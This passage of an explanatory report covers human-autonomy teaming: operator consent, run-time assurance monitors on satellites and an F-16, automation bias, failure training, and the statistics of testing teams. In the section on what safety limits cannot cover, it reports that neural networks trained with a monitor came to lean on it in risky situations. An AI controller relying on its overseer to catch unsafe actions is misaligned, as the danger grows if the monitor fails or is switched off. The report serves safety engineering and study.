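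If the accuracy score covers all 26 targets, the drones alone would have got 22 right, or about 85%, so participants added only about one correct target per mission under consent or veto.

Consent seems the best of the four when there is time for it. However, more than half of the participants had never used a drone, and five minutes is too short to show whether trained operators would keep checking after hours of correct labels. People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions tend to stop paying close attention (see the section on takeovers).

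An adaptive system could take over work when the operator is busy and return it later. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) reports an experiment with 24 participants in which the division of tasks changed during the mission. These participants identified more targets and followed procedures better than participants in an earlier experiment without this help, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. Other differences between the two experiments may explain some of the improvement.

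Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues also describe a study in which people and AI agents played a game where they had to depend on each other. Agents that recognised changes in the person's role did better than agents that kept one role or switched at random. This suggests that adaptation helps when the agent correctly identifies what the person is doing.

A machine becomes harder to predict when it reassigns work by itself. For example, a system might start labelling targets whenever an operator seems overloaded. If it mistakes a pause for recovery and stops, the operator may not realise that nobody is labelling targets. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that operators may also become reluctant to adapt their habits to a machine whose behaviour keeps changing.

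Designers can reduce this risk by limiting the machine to a few divisions of work that the operator has practised, and by having it announce each change. Asking the operator to approve every change would make the changes even more predictable, but it would add a decision when the operator is busiest.

### How run-time assurance works

A person may be too slow or too busy to stop a dangerous action, however good the screen is. Run-time assurance addresses this problem by checking each command from a complex controller against safety limits. In STARS, it works as follows:

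1. The neural network proposes a thrust.
2. A monitor uses a model of the satellite's motion to check whether the satellite could still stay within its limits after that thrust.
3. If it could, the thrust goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor substitutes the closest safe thrust or hands control to a simple backup controller.

The second step has to look ahead, because the monitor must act while the backup can still work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet crashed, but it can no longer brake in time.

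A satellite moving at speed v that can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. A 12-kilogram satellite with one newton of thrust can slow by about 0.08 metres per second every second. If it approaches another spacecraft at 1 metre per second, it needs about 6 metres to stop, so the monitor must intervene before the two are that close. STARS also has a separate speed limit that falls as satellites get closer.

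Because the monitor does not need to evaluate whether the network's plan is a good way to complete the mission, it is much easier to verify than the network, and engineers do not have to reverify it each time they retrain the network.

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, tested the STARS monitor in simulations of five satellites, using 2,000 starting positions. When one monitor handled all five satellites, they stayed within every limit in every simulation. When each satellite had its own monitor, about 9% of the simulations failed.

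All the failures involved a rule against pointing a sensor at the Sun while looking towards another satellite. Each monitor was designed on the assumption that its satellite could use full thrust to obey this rule, but sometimes the satellite also needed thrust to obey another rule. The separate monitors had no information about each other's conflicts. After Dunlap and colleagues removed the rule about the Sun, the separate monitors also passed every simulation.

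None of the 2,000 simulations failed, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15% for starting positions like those tested. That is encouraging, but very far from aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. No network was steering the satellites in these simulations. In separate runs, a controller deliberately pushed the satellites towards their limits, and they stayed within all of them.

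The approach has also worked with a trained pilot on board. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system on a modified F-16 that gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. Far from the limit, the pilot has full control. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the system enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Five flights are too few to establish how often the system would fail in years of service, but the automatic ground-collision system on other F-16s has a much longer record.

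### What a safety limit cannot cover

Run-time assurance enforces whatever limit people give it, including a wrong one. If an engineer sets a keep-out distance of 10 metres around a spacecraft whose solar panels extend 15 metres, the monitor can enforce that limit perfectly and still allow a collision. Engineers therefore have to check both that the limit is right and that the monitor enforces it.

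Some dangers are also hard to express as a limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the example of test flights, where nobody yet knows exactly how the aircraft will behave. Its proposed monitor learns from simulated flights when to warn the pilot. The warning has to come early enough for the pilot to abort the manoeuvre.

The monitor's guarantee also depends on its model of the vehicle. If a damaged thruster produces half the expected force, the satellite will need about twice the distance to stop, and the monitor may intervene too late. A wrong position reading can cause the same problem.

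A vehicle can stay within every limit and still fail at its mission, so a person or another monitor has to check the goal. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, in simulated driving, safety checks on the vehicle alone did not keep the mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty. Similarly, a satellite could inspect the wrong spacecraft from a safe distance.

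Limits can also conflict. A monitor needs fuel to move a satellite away from danger, so a strict fuel limit could prevent it from enforcing the other limits. Dunlap and colleagues instead had a backup controller act before the satellite exceeded the fuel limit, moving it into an orbit around its target that takes no fuel to maintain. That orbit avoids a collision with the target but may not satisfy every other limit, such as keeping a sensor pointed away from the Sun.

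Finally, a monitor can affect the controller it supervises. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues report that networks trained with a monitor came to depend on it in risky situations unless the training penalised interventions. A network that depends on its monitor would be more dangerous if the monitor failed or an operator turned off one of the monitor's limits.

### Procedures for checking the machine

To reduce automation bias, an organisation can have people record their own answer before they see the machine's, so that the two judgements are made separately. In the quiz tournament, the AI seldom misled teams that had to answer first. But the tournament had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the result may have had other causes.

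Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes as long as doing the task without help, and people may become attached to their first answer. It would also give up much of the time that AI saved in the Swedish breast-screening trial. A hospital could require it for a random sample of cases, which would keep doctors in practice and show how often they and the AI disagree.

A second reader can catch errors that one person misses, but helps less when both rely on the same misleading data. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made no fewer errors than students working alone. The second reader should therefore have different data, or at least form an opinion before hearing the first reader's.

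Call-outs address a different problem, which is that one team member may not know what another has seen. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display. The display did not show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander phoned a staff member to make sure he had. A spoken report and a reply quickly confirm that both people know about an event.

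Call-outs can also spread a mistake. On the Vincennes, a petty officer repeatedly announced that the airliner was descending, and others accepted it. A report such as "12,000 feet and climbing, from the radar display" would be safer than "descending", since it gives a number and a source that someone else can check. But longer reports add more talking when the crew may already have too much to listen to.

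An organisation can also limit how fast a machine sends proposals. If a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle at most 30 proposals an hour, and a limit of 20 would leave time for difficult ones. The machine could hold back the rest or send only its best proposals. The case for a limit rests on this arithmetic, not on any experiment cited here. A limit would be dangerous in missile defence, where a delayed proposal may be the one needed to stop an attack.

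### Practising with failures

Trainees who have seen a machine fail are more likely to notice when it fails again. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A software aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the students were told that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, where it missed two of ten faults.

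During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Error | Experienced missed alarms in training | Only warned about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with failures made a large difference at the first missed alarm. By the second, the group without this practice had learned almost as much from experiencing the first one. In a real spacecraft, though, the first missed alarm might kill the crew, so it is better to learn this lesson in a simulator.

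Experience of missed alarms did not help students reject a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more often while the aid was silent. Training should therefore include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. Even careful checking may not be enough, because a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it.

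These results partly conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A warning alone did little in this experiment, but experiencing a failure clearly reduced one kind of error. But each group had only about a dozen students, who took the test straight after training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last for months or apply to experienced crews.

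But students who had experienced missed alarms also checked about a third more readings while the system seemed normal, which left less time for other tasks. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do. If trainees see an aid miss 20% of faults when the real figure is 0.1%, they may check it too much or stop using it. Trainers should tell them the real rate and explain that failures are deliberately more common in the simulator.

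### Practising by hand and as a team

Manual practice is meant to preserve the skills people need when they take over from a machine. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of several aids. This finding supports manual practice but does not show how much is enough.

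Organisations can provide this practice in a simulator, or during real work when conditions are easy. Practising during real work is cheaper and more realistic, but people must do without the machine's help. If a hospital has doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, the doctors might preserve their skills but miss growths in those patients.

Joint training includes everyone who has to share information and the machine they will use. Klein, Woods and colleagues argue that members of skilled teams learn to predict each other by working together for a long time, and that organisations with high turnover have to rely more on fixed procedures. In the drone experiment described in the first section, the software pilot communicated poorly, which made coordination worse among the people too. Training each person separately with the software might not reveal that effect.

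A software update can make some of this experience out of date. If an update changes when a drone signals for help, the crew may wait for a signal that no longer comes. Organisations should repeat the relevant exercises after important updates, which adds to the cost of improving the machine.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

This ranking is based only on how well each remedy has worked with trained users. A remedy may rank low because it is ineffective or because researchers have not tested it properly.

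| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic safety limits | Pilots saved in service, and flight tests in which a pilot tried to break the limits |
| 2 | Concentrating second readers on risky cases | A large breast-screening trial, although it tested this together with AI support |
| 3 | Manual practice | Signs of skill loss among pilots and doctors, but no direct test of the remedy |
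| 4 | Practice with machine failures | A large effect on one kind of error, among students |
| 5 | Requiring consent | Better accuracy and lower workload, mostly among novices |
| 6 | Transparency, adaptive allocation, deciding first, call-outs and rate limits | Small or indirect studies, accidents, or reasoning alone |

Some of these remedies conflict. Letting operators turn off a safety limit makes a machine easier to direct and helps when the limit is wrong, but it removes the protection best supported by evidence. SpaceShipTwo's redesigned feather lock is a sensible compromise because pilots can override it only with a separate, deliberate action.

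Getting an operator's consent takes time, so a drone seconds from a collision should turn away automatically. The operator should approve decisions that can wait, such as which target to inspect next.

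## How can a team be tested before lives depend on it?

A fair test gives the same cases to the team, the person alone and the machine alone. If the machine alone does best, the person is lowering performance, at least on what the test measures. An organisation also needs to know how often the team fails badly, which is much harder to find out.

### Comparing the team with its better member

Teams of people and AI usually do better than the people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better member, measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

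One study they cite shows how much the outcome can depend on the task. Participants saw an AI's prediction for each case, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, teams scored 0.46 higher than the person alone when the person was stronger, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Teams also scored 0.27 lower than their stronger member on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They scored 0.19 higher on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, though that gain could be due to chance.

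The AI systems in those experiments are now far out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer results do not support the idea that teams were improving. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results. Teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better member. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown that the person was making things worse.

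Teams in the newer analysis did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person who redoes all the work of a more capable AI has many chances to overrule it wrongly.

The participants may also have had too little practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but were not told the correct answers, teams scored 0.31 below the better member. When they received both, teams scored about 0.3 above it, although the true difference could be zero. No experiment directly compared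 feedback with no feedback, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a crew should practise with a machine and see its mistakes before anyone measures how well they work together.

Another option is to combine the answers statistically, so that nobody has to decide whom to believe. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors that cancelled out. This is practical only when there is time for everyone to answer separately.

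Average accuracy is a poor guide when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that in 10,000 cases a machine alone makes 40 minor errors and 4 fatal ones, while the team makes 80 minor errors and 1 fatal one. The machine is more accurate, but most hospitals would rightly choose the team. The test conditions also have to be fair, unlike those in the Air Force planning experiment described earlier, which favoured the software.

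### Why rare failures escape testing

A dangerous team can pass a long series of tests. If the team fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A team that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials in a row.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, testers can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

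(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
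| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 411 years |

Showing that a team fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials if there are no failures, and about 47,000 if there is one. These figures apply only if the trials resemble real operations. Thirty thousand trials with the same ten operators would show much less about other operators than about those ten, and a software update could make the earlier trials irrelevant.

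A computer can test the machine in thousands of simulated flights without supervision, and it can search for the conditions in which the machine performs worst. Trials that include people are slower because they have to run in real time.

### What planted faults add

Testers can greatly reduce the number of human trials by planting faults. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 1 flight in 1,000, and an organisation will accept a resulting crash in at most 1 flight in 10,000. The team then has to recover from at least 90% of these faults. If it recovers from all 29 planted faults in a test, testers can be 95% confident that it meets this standard. With ordinary flights, they would need about 30,000 without such a crash to reach the same confidence.

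The shortcut works only if testers know how often the fault occurs and can make the planted fault as confusing as a real one. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not meet the second condition because they omitted the false warnings that the pilots faced.

Operators tend to respond better when they expect a fault, so the most realistic test is probably a single fault late in a long, uneventful session. But each crew can be truly surprised only once, so 29 surprises require 29 crews. Testers also cannot plant faults that nobody has thought of, and for those they depend on varied scenarios and records from real operations.

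### Measuring awareness, trust and workload

Designers cannot work out what to fix from a count of failures, because an operator who missed a fault may not have seen it, may have misunderstood it, or may have assumed the machine would handle it.

To measure situation awareness, experimenters can pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, did this with 31 people who used a simplified aircraft simulator. The participants watched gauges, took over when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and moved fuel between tanks. The questions covered all three levels of awareness:

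- Perception: is this pump switched on?
- Understanding: is the fuel level in this tank rising?
- Projection: will this tank go outside its limits in the next 30 seconds?

At each pause, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. This tests what people know, not how aware they feel. Someone who guessed would get about half right, so a single pause gives only a rough score. The method also can't be used in a real aircraft in flight, because it requires blanking the screens.

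Trust is an attitude, so experimenters usually ask people to rate it. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss and colleagues had 12 participants supervise software that searched satellite data for troop movements. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". They also completed a standard 12-question survey after each six-minute trial, and the two measures agreed fairly well. People similarly rate their workload on scales for such things as mental demand, effort and time pressure.

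Rindfuss and colleagues tracked participants' behaviour by recording how often they reviewed the software's classifications, how long they spent on them and how often they disagreed. These records can be hard to interpret, because a participant who stopped reviewing might have trusted the software or been busy with a second task, choosing places for the satellites to scan.

Testers can learn more by measuring how often an operator accepts the machine's recommendations when they are right and, separately, when they are wrong. An operator who accepts 95% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones is using the machine fairly well. An operator who accepts 95% of both is not usefully checking the recommendations, however much or little they say they trust the machine.

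### Reading the operator's state from body signals

Body sensors might reveal trust or awareness without interrupting the operator. In both the satellite and aircraft experiments, researchers measured participants' heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. They then built models to predict participants' trust ratings or awareness scores.

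Both groups judged their models by Q², which measures how well a model predicts data that the researchers did not use to build it:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions give a Q² of 1. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a model that does worse than this has a negative Q².

The satellite experiment produced 2,304 trust ratings, and the model predicted the held-out ones with an average Q² of 0.64. Its typical error was about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.21 for always guessing the average. This is a strong result, but the model had been trained on other trials by the same people on the same days. Its predictions got worse when Rindfuss and colleagues held out all of a person's data, so it is not ready for use with new operators.

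Some participants consistently gave high ratings and others consistently low ones, so part of the model's success may come from learning each person's usual level of trust. The model also used questionnaires and mouse clicks, so 0.64 does not show how accurately body signals alone predict trust. Its predictions were less accurate for people whose trust changed sharply, although a supervisor may need to know about exactly those changes.

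Smith and colleagues had more difficulty predicting situation awareness. The table gives the Q² of their models.

| Model | Perception | Understanding | Projection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate model for each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Brain electrical activity and eye tracking only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
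| First model, with awareness scores shuffled | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

The first model predicted understanding no better than always guessing the average. To check whether the other results were flukes, Smith and colleagues shuffled the awareness scores 50 times, so they no longer matched the signals. None of the models using shuffled scores did as well as the real one, which is good evidence that the signals contain some information about awareness.

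That information is still limited. A Q² of 0.36 means the typical error is only about 20% smaller than from guessing the average. Smith and colleagues say such predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real time. They also built the models with data from every participant, so they did not test the models on new people.

The scores they predicted were averages over three successive pauses. Averaging reduces the effect of lucky guesses but can hide a brief lapse. Neighbouring averages also share some answers, which may have made the held-out scores easier to predict. The shuffling would not have revealed this.

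Because people differ, one approach is to build a model for each person. In a study of trust and brain activity, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) did this for ten students who supervised a simulated space station robot arm. Personal models might suit astronauts, who train together for years and could provide plenty of data. They would be harder to use in a hospital where the staff change every shift.

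Operators would also have to wear the sensors. Electrodes that record brain activity were among the most useful in the aircraft experiment, but they often took the longest to attach and were sensitive to movement. For now, body signals seem better suited to detecting when attention slips in a simulator than to deciding during an emergency whether a machine should take control.

### From students to trained crews

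Much of the evidence about teams comes from people who do not do the job. Only seven of the 31 participants in the aircraft experiment had ever flown an aircraft. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 studies and found some clear and consistent results, but they called for research into how a team's characteristics affect its performance. Without knowing how, it is hard to predict whether a result will hold with different people or a longer task.

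In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They found that research had shifted since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied settings with higher stakes, but they still want more studies that follow teams over time and in their usual surroundings. They did not formally grade the studies' quality, so the review does not establish how good the evidence is.

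The direction of an effect probably carries over to professionals more often than its size does. In the mammography experiment, for example, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience but misled the most experienced much less. Testers also cannot assume that professionals will always do better than students, because the experienced pilots who shut down an engine remembered fire indicators that had never been there.

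Students are useful for finding confusing displays and comparing early designs, but measurements used in safety decisions should come from trained crews. Professionals are scarce, and even the Daphne-AT missions had only 16 astronaut-like participants. Testers could run the same scenario with many students and a few professionals, then rely on the students' results only where the two groups behave alike. However, with so few professionals, this comparison would reveal only large differences between the groups.

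### Testing in stages

Designers can look for failures before they have a machine to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the person and the machine as running separate loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, perhaps at very different speeds. Analysts draw both loops and mark where information passes between them. They then ask how each exchange could fail, and trace the causes and effects through the diagram.

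Larwood and colleagues invent an example in which software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If a small change in the data makes the software rearrange the order, a busy controller may be unable to follow its recommendations. The controller might then ignore the software or accept an order without understanding it. Designers could prevent this by having the software change its recommendation only when the benefit is large enough. Testers could later shift the arrival times by a few seconds and count how often the order changes. The example is only an illustration, so it is unclear how many real problems their method would catch.

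*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* recommends testing a prototype in increasingly realistic stages, with criteria for moving from each stage to the next. Its case study is a neural network that kept a small satellite's sensor pointed at a target and away from the Sun.

| Stage | What is real | In the case study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the software | Thousands of tests, including searches for difficult cases |
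| Flight processor | The spacecraft's computer, connected to a simulator | Ten tests, which exposed a calculation error and commands that came too often |
| Hardware | The computer and attitude control equipment | Eight tests |
| Physical emulation | Robot arms, drones or other devices that imitate a spacecraft's motion | Skipped, because the tests did not involve sensing |
| Operators | The people and their controls | Not included |
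| Flight | The whole spacecraft | The satellite kept its sensor away from the Sun |

Eight hardware tests are far too few to measure a failure rate. Even if all eight had succeeded, the true rate could have been as high as 31%. These stages are valuable because they reveal mistakes while engineers can still fix them, as the processor tests did.

After the flight, the engineers ran ground simulations using the satellite's actual starting conditions, and the results closely matched what it did in orbit. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate, but a forecast made before the flight would have been less exact because nobody could have known those conditions precisely.

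Monitoring continues during the flight. The project included a watchdog, a program that estimates how well the network will perform. Its estimate began to fall about 900 seconds into the test. At about 1,250 seconds, as the satellite turned away from the Sun, it stopped meeting its pointing requirement. An operator would have had nearly six minutes' notice. One correct warning does not show how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

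The case study tested the machine but not the team. The framework recommends testing controls and handovers with operators early in development. It also suggests adding faulty sensors and actuators to the hardware tests, which the project had not yet done. Testers could combine these ideas by planting a hardware fault without warning the supervising operator. The first real missions could then involve situations where waiting is safe, such as operating uncrewed satellites far from other spacecraft, so that the team experiences real failures before lives are at risk.
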